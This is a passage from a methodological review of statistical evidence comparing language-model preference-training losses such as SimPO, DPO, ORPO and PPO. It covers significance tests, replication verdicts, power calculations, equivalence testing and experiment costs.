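Meng and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of their tries, but results from Gorbatovski and colleagues allow a rough estimate. With Llama 8B, their best DPO configuration out of 18 scored 0.66 points more than the average of the top three. In 18 draws from a normal distribution, that gap averages 0.41 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.6 points. The same calculation gives 1.2 points for SimPO and 2.7 for IPO. SimPO's extra tries would then be worth about 0.7 to 1.6 points.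 (ORPO's best run was far better than its next two, which gives a standard deviation of almost 7 points, so the estimate could be much too low.)

The range of values tried may matter more than how many are tried. Meng and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ can raise the win rate in the Mistral Base setting, but the lowest value they tried for DPO was 0.01. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points in their Llama 3 Base setting, but by only 0.8 points in a similar setting where Gorbatovski and colleagues tried lower values for DPO.

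If tuning explains all of that difference, it added 3 points. This may be an overestimate, because the studies used different versions of Llama and different training details. Subtracting 3 points from each of the four leads leaves an average lead of 2.0 points, with a t-test p-value of about 0.04. A lead for SimPO is still plausible after this adjustment, but a five-point lead is not.

### Arena-Hard and tasks with fixed answers

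The same nine losses rank differently on other benchmarks. The last column below uses the average accuracy on six benchmarks with fixed answers, which cover knowledge, science, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. The bottom row gives Iman and Davenport's statistic, whose threshold is again 2.36.

| Loss | Mean rank, AlpacaEval 2 | Mean rank, Arena-Hard | Mean rank, six fixed-answer benchmarks |
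|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1.00 | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| R-DPO | 2.25 | 4.25 | 6.50 |
| DPO | 2.75 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| KTO | 5.13 | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| IPO | 5.75 | 4.50 | 7.00 |
| ORPO | 6.13 | 6.00 | 3.75 |
| RRHF | 6.25 | 6.50 | 5.25 |
| SLiC-HF | 7.50 | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| CPO | 8.25 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| *Statistic* | 13.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

On Arena-Hard, the test can't rule out that all nine losses are equally good, even though SimPO came first in three settings and second in the other. The other eight changed rank so much between settings that their order could easily be due to chance. CPO, for example, came first with Mistral Instruct and last with Llama 3 Base.

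SimPO's leads over DPO on Arena-Hard were 6.2, 4.7, 7.5 and 1.2 points. The exact p-value is again 0.125. The t-test gives 0.04, and the Bayesian test gives a 97% probability that SimPO is practically better. The average lead of 4.9 points is almost the same as on AlpacaEval 2, but the leads vary more.

SimPO also leads in the two later comparisons, by 1.3 points and, for Gemma, by 0.2 points. This gives it six wins out of six and a p-value of 0.031. But the 0.2-point lead comes from the best of three SimPO models trained with different learning rates, and the three averaged 0.3 points less than DPO. Using their average turns the sixth win into a small loss and raises the p-value to 0.0625. The result is therefore significant with the best model but not with the average of all three.

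With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO have the same published MT-Bench rating, to one decimal place, in all four settings.

On the six fixed-answer benchmarks, SimPO scored 0.1 points higher than DPO in one setting and 0.1 to 0.6 points lower in the others. KTO and ORPO have the best mean ranks there, although the differences between losses are not significant under the test. ORPO's advantage comes largely from mathematics. On GSM8K it beat DPO by 11 to 20 points in three of the four settings and scored 3.5 points lower in the fourth. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ORPO's supervised fine-tuning term, which helps the model keep skills it had before preference training. Ranking the losses by how well they preserve such skills would give quite a different order from ranking them by chat benchmarks alone.

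### The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues

Five of the settings in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results provide an independent check: summaries and chat with Llama 3B, chat with Llama 8B, and mathematics with Qwen 7B and 14B. The chat scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Loss | Mean rank over five settings | Average difference from DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.6 | – |
| IPO | 2.7 | +0.1 |
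| ORPO (revised) | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SimPO | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.9 | −1.4 |
| NCA | 5.8 | −1.5 |
| APO-Zero | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| ASFT | 6.6 | −2.8 |

The Friedman statistic is 13.75, slightly below its threshold of 14.07. Iman and Davenport's version is 2.59, slightly above its threshold of 2.36, so the evidence that the losses differ at all is borderline. The largest gap in mean rank is 4.0, below the Nemenyi critical difference of 4.70, so no pair differs significantly.

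SimPO beat DPO in two of the five settings and lost in three, with a signed-rank p-value of 0.31. The Bayesian test, with the same prior and region as before, gives a probability of about 90% that the two are practically equivalent and about 10% that DPO is better. In the original four settings it gave 99.3% for SimPO. Both figures are correct descriptions of their own samples, and together they show how little such a probability says about settings outside the sample. (Averaging across these five settings is questionable, since a point of win rate and a point of accuracy in mathematics may not be worth the same. The signs of the differences don't have that problem.)

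In the original four settings, IPO trailed DPO by 3.3, 6.5, 3.8 and 4.7 points. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.007, close to SimPO's 0.003. But Gorbatovski and colleagues tried a wider range of hyperparameters and found IPO level with DPO on average and 1.4 points ahead in chat with Llama 8B. A consistent difference across four settings was therefore not enough to predict what another team would find. The most likely reason is that the tuning put IPO at a disadvantage in all four, although the model versions and training details also changed.

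### PPO, online training and pairwise losses

The same tests apply to the claims about PPO and online training, though these come from different experiments. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, PPO led DPO on all five preference data sets, but by more than one point on only two. The Bayesian test that treats differences within one point as negligible therefore gives a 97% probability that PPO and DPO are practically equivalent. A real lead can still be too small to justify the extra computing. Xu and colleagues found larger leads in programming, but their experiments compared the methods less evenly.

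Online training won on all four data sets in Tang and colleagues' experiments, so the exact p-value is again 0.125. Li shows that generating fresh answers isn't enough to beat DPO. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.1% with DPO and 58.0% with the online method SGRPO, a gap far larger than the variation between three seeds. But two other online methods, GSPO and CISPO, which differ from SGRPO in the loss, reached only 39.6% and 5.2% after one epoch of training. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, even SGRPO was 1.5 points behind DPO.

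For pairwise and pointwise losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues provide three matched pairs in mathematics, each tested on two Qwen models:

| Scoring rule | Pairwise lead, Qwen 7B | Pairwise lead, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| AlphaPO | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| f-DPO variant | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons. The p-value would be 0.031 if the comparisons were independent, but each starting model was used in three of them, so the evidence is weaker. It still adds to the permutation test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, because it rules out some other difference between the two groups of losses as the explanation. The pairwise advantage did not appear in Li's runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the pointwise losses Cal-DPO and KTO scored 2.4 and 0.7 points above DPO. Neither difference was significant, and Li did not tune the losses.

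### Verdicts on seven claims

None of the seven claims in the next table is rated "supported", which would require that the claim passed a suitable test and that other researchers, with comparable tuning, confirmed it in varied settings. A claim is "supported within stated settings" if the evidence favours it under the conditions given, even if no single test settles it. It is "contradicted" if the better evidence is against it, and "unresolved" if the evidence is too weak or inconsistent to judge the claim either way.

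| Claim | Evidence | Test result | Replication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO beats DPO | Led by 3.8 to 6.4 points in four settings | Signed-rank p = 0.125; t-test p = 0.003; Bayesian probability 99% | Gorbatovski and colleagues found a near tie; with a new judge, Pang and colleagues found no lead in two Base settings but 5 points in Llama 3 Instruct | Supported within stated settings: length-controlled win rate, instruction-tuned starting model, original tuning |
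| ORPO beats DPO | Trailed in chat by 0.4 to 11.8 points in four settings | Signed-rank p = 0.125, in DPO's favour | The original version trailed by 8.6 points with Llama 8B, about eight standard errors; Li found a lead of 4.1 points in mathematics, not significant after correction | Contradicted for the original version in chat; unresolved in mathematics |
| KTO is at least as good as DPO | Trailed in chat by 2.0 to 7.2 points in four settings | Signed-rank p = 0.125, in DPO's favour | Kim and colleagues found leads of 11 and 19 points in chat; Li's five seeds give a 95% interval of −2.5 to +3.9 points in mathematics | Unresolved |
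| IPO beats DPO | Trailed in chat by 3.3 to 6.5 points in four settings | t-test p = 0.007, in DPO's favour | Level on average after retuning by Gorbatovski and colleagues; 2.6 points ahead in Li's runs (p = 0.061) | Unresolved |
| PPO beats DPO | Led by 0.7 points on average over five data sets | Signed-rank p = 0.0625; t-test p = 0.04; 97% probability of practical equivalence | Xu and colleagues found larger leads in programming; Spangher and colleagues found DPO ahead by 10 and 11 points when both used fresh answers | Supported within stated settings: a small average lead over offline DPO |
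| Online training beats offline training | Higher peak on four data sets out of four with the same loss | Signed-rank p = 0.125 | *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found online DPO significantly better than offline DPO; Li's online methods ranged from best to worst | Supported within stated settings: the same loss in both conditions and reliable labels |
| Pairwise losses beat pointwise losses | All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones in chat with Llama 8B | Permutation p = 0.014 | Similar results with Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, weaker or absent with smaller models; one team ran all of these | Supported within stated settings: offline training of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters |

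## How many settings, runs and prompts a convincing comparison needs

Many published comparisons of preference losses have too few settings and training runs to show which loss is better in general, and extra prompts would barely help.

### Three sources of error

Suppose researchers compare losses A and B in $S$ settings. In each setting they train $R$ runs per loss and test every model on $n$ new prompts. The variance of A's estimated average lead is then roughly

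$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{SR} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{Sn}$$

Here $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_p$ are standard deviations: $\sigma_s$ measures how much A's true lead varies across settings, $\sigma_r$ how much one loss's score varies across runs, and $\sigma_p$ how much the difference between the two losses' scores varies across prompts. Adding runs per setting mainly reduces the variance from runs, adding prompts reduces only the variance from prompts, and adding settings reduces the variance from all three sources.

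Results can vary widely between settings. On reasoning tasks, *DEPART* found that a language model's advantage typically shifted by about 12 points from one benchmark to another, while models differed overall by only about 6. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about 1% of the variation in scores to repeating the same evaluation, and far more to the combination of system and benchmark. Both papers compared finished models, so their results only suggest what to expect when comparing training losses.

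The formula assumes new prompts in each setting, but researchers usually reuse one benchmark. If its prompts happen to favor loss A, A gets an advantage in every setting, and adding settings won't remove that error. Researchers can avoid the problem by limiting their claim to that benchmark, because the choice of prompts then adds no error. NIST distinguishes in the same way between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on all questions like them.

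None of these repetitions reduces the error from a fixed choice such as the judge. Messing recommends averaging over several such choices or reporting how much the result depends on them.

### A design for a two-point gain

Suppose A's true average lead in win rate is 2 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Let $\sigma_s$ be 2 points, $\sigma_r$ 1.5 and $\sigma_p$ 40, with 800 prompts per setting. The value for $\sigma_p$ matches the earlier example of paired answers. The value for $\sigma_s$ is a guess. SimPO's leads over DPO had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.7 on Arena-Hard, but those figures include noise.

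With three runs per loss, the lead measured in one setting has a variance of $4 + 1.5 + 2 = 7.5$. For 80% power, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes 15 settings. A t-test needs 17 because it estimates the variance from the measured leads.

Three runs per setting may look wasteful. With one run per loss, 23 settings would be enough, for a total of 46 runs instead of 102. But each new setting also needs tuning. If tuning takes $C$ runs per setting for the two losses together, the cheapest number of final runs per loss is

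$$R = \sigma_r\sqrt{\frac{C}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_p^2/n}}$$

With 12 tuning runs per loss, $C$ is 24 and $R$ is $1.5\sqrt{24/6} = 3$. The design takes $17 \times (24 + 6) = 510$ runs. The table compares it with worse designs that use the same tuning in each setting.

| Settings | Final runs per loss in each | Prompts in each | Total runs | Variance from settings + runs + prompts | Standard error | Power |
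|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 800 | 510 | 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.12 | 0.66 | 81% |
| 4 | 51 | 800 | 504 | 1.00 + 0.02 + 0.50 | 1.23 | 21% |
| 4 | 51 | Unlimited | 504 | 1.00 + 0.02 + 0 | 1.01 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 800 | 104 | 1.00 + 1.13 + 0.50 | 1.62 | 14% |
| 4 | 1 | Unlimited | 104 | 1.00 + 1.13 + 0 | 1.46 | 16% |

With a t-test, spending the same budget on four settings cuts the power from 81% to 21%, and unlimited prompts would raise it only to 28%. An exact signed-rank test on four settings has zero power.

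The required number of settings depends heavily on $\sigma_s$, rising from 11 if $\sigma_s$ is 1 point to 41 if it is 4. Comparing a new loss with eight older ones under a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 17 settings to 28. The settings also have to be reasonably independent, so 17 combinations of three models and six data sets would count as fewer than 17 independent settings.

### Low power in language research

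In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined claims of record scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, and estimated the smallest improvement that each test set could detect with 80% power. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was well below that. On MRPC, for example, with its 1,725 test items, the smallest detectable improvement was 1.6 points and the average claim was 0.6. Only 46% of the comparisons they collected would have had adequate power.

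Low power also makes published gains look too large. Suppose 65% of people prefer system B to system A. In a sample of 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 (72%) prefer B, which happens about 30% of the time. If journals publish only significant results, every published result in B's favour from a sample this size will overstate the preference by at least seven percentage points.

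Card and colleagues recommend calculating power by simulation. Researchers assume an effect size and an amount of variation, generate thousands of artificial data sets, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result is significant. Simulation also works for tests with no simple power formula. In a comparison of preference losses, each artificial data set would include random variation between settings, runs and prompts.

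Recent work shows that low power remains common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the chance that each of eight safety test suites would detect a drop in a model's rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 0.5%. Their power ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating statistical power before an evaluation, and cites an example from Miller in which more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses Miller's approach to decide how many games language models should play, with separate variances for opponents and seeds. A similar calculation would work for comparing losses, with settings in place of opponents. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates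 confidence intervals and paired tests from scores on individual prompts, but researchers still have to plan the training runs themselves.

### Showing that two losses perform equally well

To show that two losses, A and B, are equally good, researchers first declare a margin, which plays the same role as the limits of a region of practical equivalence. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that A is better by at least the margin and one against the hypothesis that B is. If both tests reject at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the losses are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

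Suppose A leads by an average of 0.3 points across the 17 settings, with a standard error of 0.66. The 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.5, which establishes equivalence within 2 points but not within 1.

The Bayesian calculation is similar, but with a flat prior, a rule requiring 95% posterior probability inside the region needs slightly more data than the two tests. The tests allow up to 5% probability beyond each limit, while the rule allows only 5% in total.

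The table shows how many settings each claim needs for 80% power, with three runs per loss and the same variances as before.

| Claim | True lead | Settings needed |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 2 points | 17 |
| A and B are within 2 points | 0 | 18 |
| A and B are within 2 points | 1 point | 48 |
| A and B are within 1 point | 0 | 66 |

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes almost the same amount of data as showing that one is better, if the equivalence margin is the same size as the effect to be detected. In practice, equivalence usually needs much more data because two losses are rarely exactly equal and because a margin has to be small to be useful. A 2-point margin is little use to someone who cares about 2-point gains.

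*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applies this reasoning to training runs in a single setting. In its main example, two ways of training an image model were run twice each, and their average scores differed by 0.0056 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods would count as equivalent if their true difference was less than 0.01. Even if they were equally good, two runs each gave only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method, or 42 if the true difference were 0.0056.

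These numbers depend on the variation between runs, which researchers usually have to estimate from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tested pilots of five runs per method, using 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Experiments planned from these pilots had 60% to 66% power instead of the intended 80%, because most pilots underestimated the variation. Planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance raised power to 78–80% but required about one and a half times as many runs. Small pilots also miss rare failures. If 5% of runs collapse, a pilot of ten runs will include no collapse 60% of the time.

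They also warn against counting the variation between test questions when the claim concerns a fixed benchmark. On one sentiment task, counting it would have raised the number of runs needed per method from 5 to 20.

Developers often claim equivalence without this kind of evidence. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None included a margin set in advance. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two compression methods on 1,000 mathematics questions. The compressed models' accuracy differed by only 0.6 points, but on 17.7% of questions one model was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. That sample gives only about 60% power because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,780 questions.

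### Tuning, seeds and a plan made in advance

Both losses should get the same number of tuning runs, over ranges wide enough that the best values don't fall at the edge, because comparing them in more settings can't correct an unfair tuning budget. Even equal numbers of runs are not perfectly fair, since SimPO has a margin to tune as well as $\beta$ and so gets a coarser search than DPO.

Researchers should retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds. They should also select it using prompts that are not in the final benchmark, because it may happen to suit the prompts used to select it.

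*Towards Inferential Reproducibility* (2023) suggests treating variation between hyperparameters as another source of noise in the statistical test. The test then measures how well a loss works over a range of configurations, which may matter more to someone who can't do much tuning.

Using the same seeds for both losses can reduce noise, but not reliably. In the example, even a correlation of 0.5 between runs with the same seed lowers the number of settings needed only from 17 to 16. In two comparisons by Knopov and Shvai, the correlation was negative, and planning for matched pairs would have required 36 runs in total instead of 28 in one comparison and 28 instead of 20 in the other. With only ten pairs in each comparison, those correlations could have been due to chance.

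Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing the results, which stops researchers from picking whichever analysis favours their loss function. A plan for comparing preference losses should state the settings, tuning ranges, number of runs, benchmark, judge, statistical test and margin.

A written prediction also makes failures visible. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that training examples selected for their reasoning structure would beat randomly chosen ones by more than 2 points. The difference was 0.5 points, and they reported that selection had no effect. Plans can change for good reasons, and Singh recorded each change as a dated amendment.

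### What repetition costs

Repeating runs is cheap with small models. Li's runs cost about $3 each, or $705 in all. At that price, the 510-run design would cost about $1,500, plus the cost of judging the answers. Twelve tuning tries for each of the 20 losses would have added 240 runs and roughly doubled the cost of Li's study.

This soon becomes impractical with larger models. At $100 per run, 510 runs cost $51,000, and at $10,000 they cost $5.1 million. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford the 11 to 40 seeds per recipe they needed. They recommend at least repeating one configuration with a new seed before testing any changes to the recipe. One repeat won't measure the variation precisely, but it can show that the variation is too large for the planned comparisons to be informative.

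Rankings can change with scale, as SimPO's did in Li's runs, so small models can't fully replace large ones in a comparison. Adding more small models gives a more precise estimate of the average lead among small models, but it doesn't show what happens in large ones. Researchers could use small models to discard weak loss functions and include several larger sizes to see whether the lead changes with scale.

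Several teams could also share the work. If 17 teams each took one setting and followed the same plan, each would need 30 runs, or $3,000 at $100 per run. They would have to publish the score of every run, including the disappointing ones.

A team that can run only one large setting can still make a narrower claim about that setting. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten runs per loss give 80% power to detect a two-point difference on a fixed benchmark.
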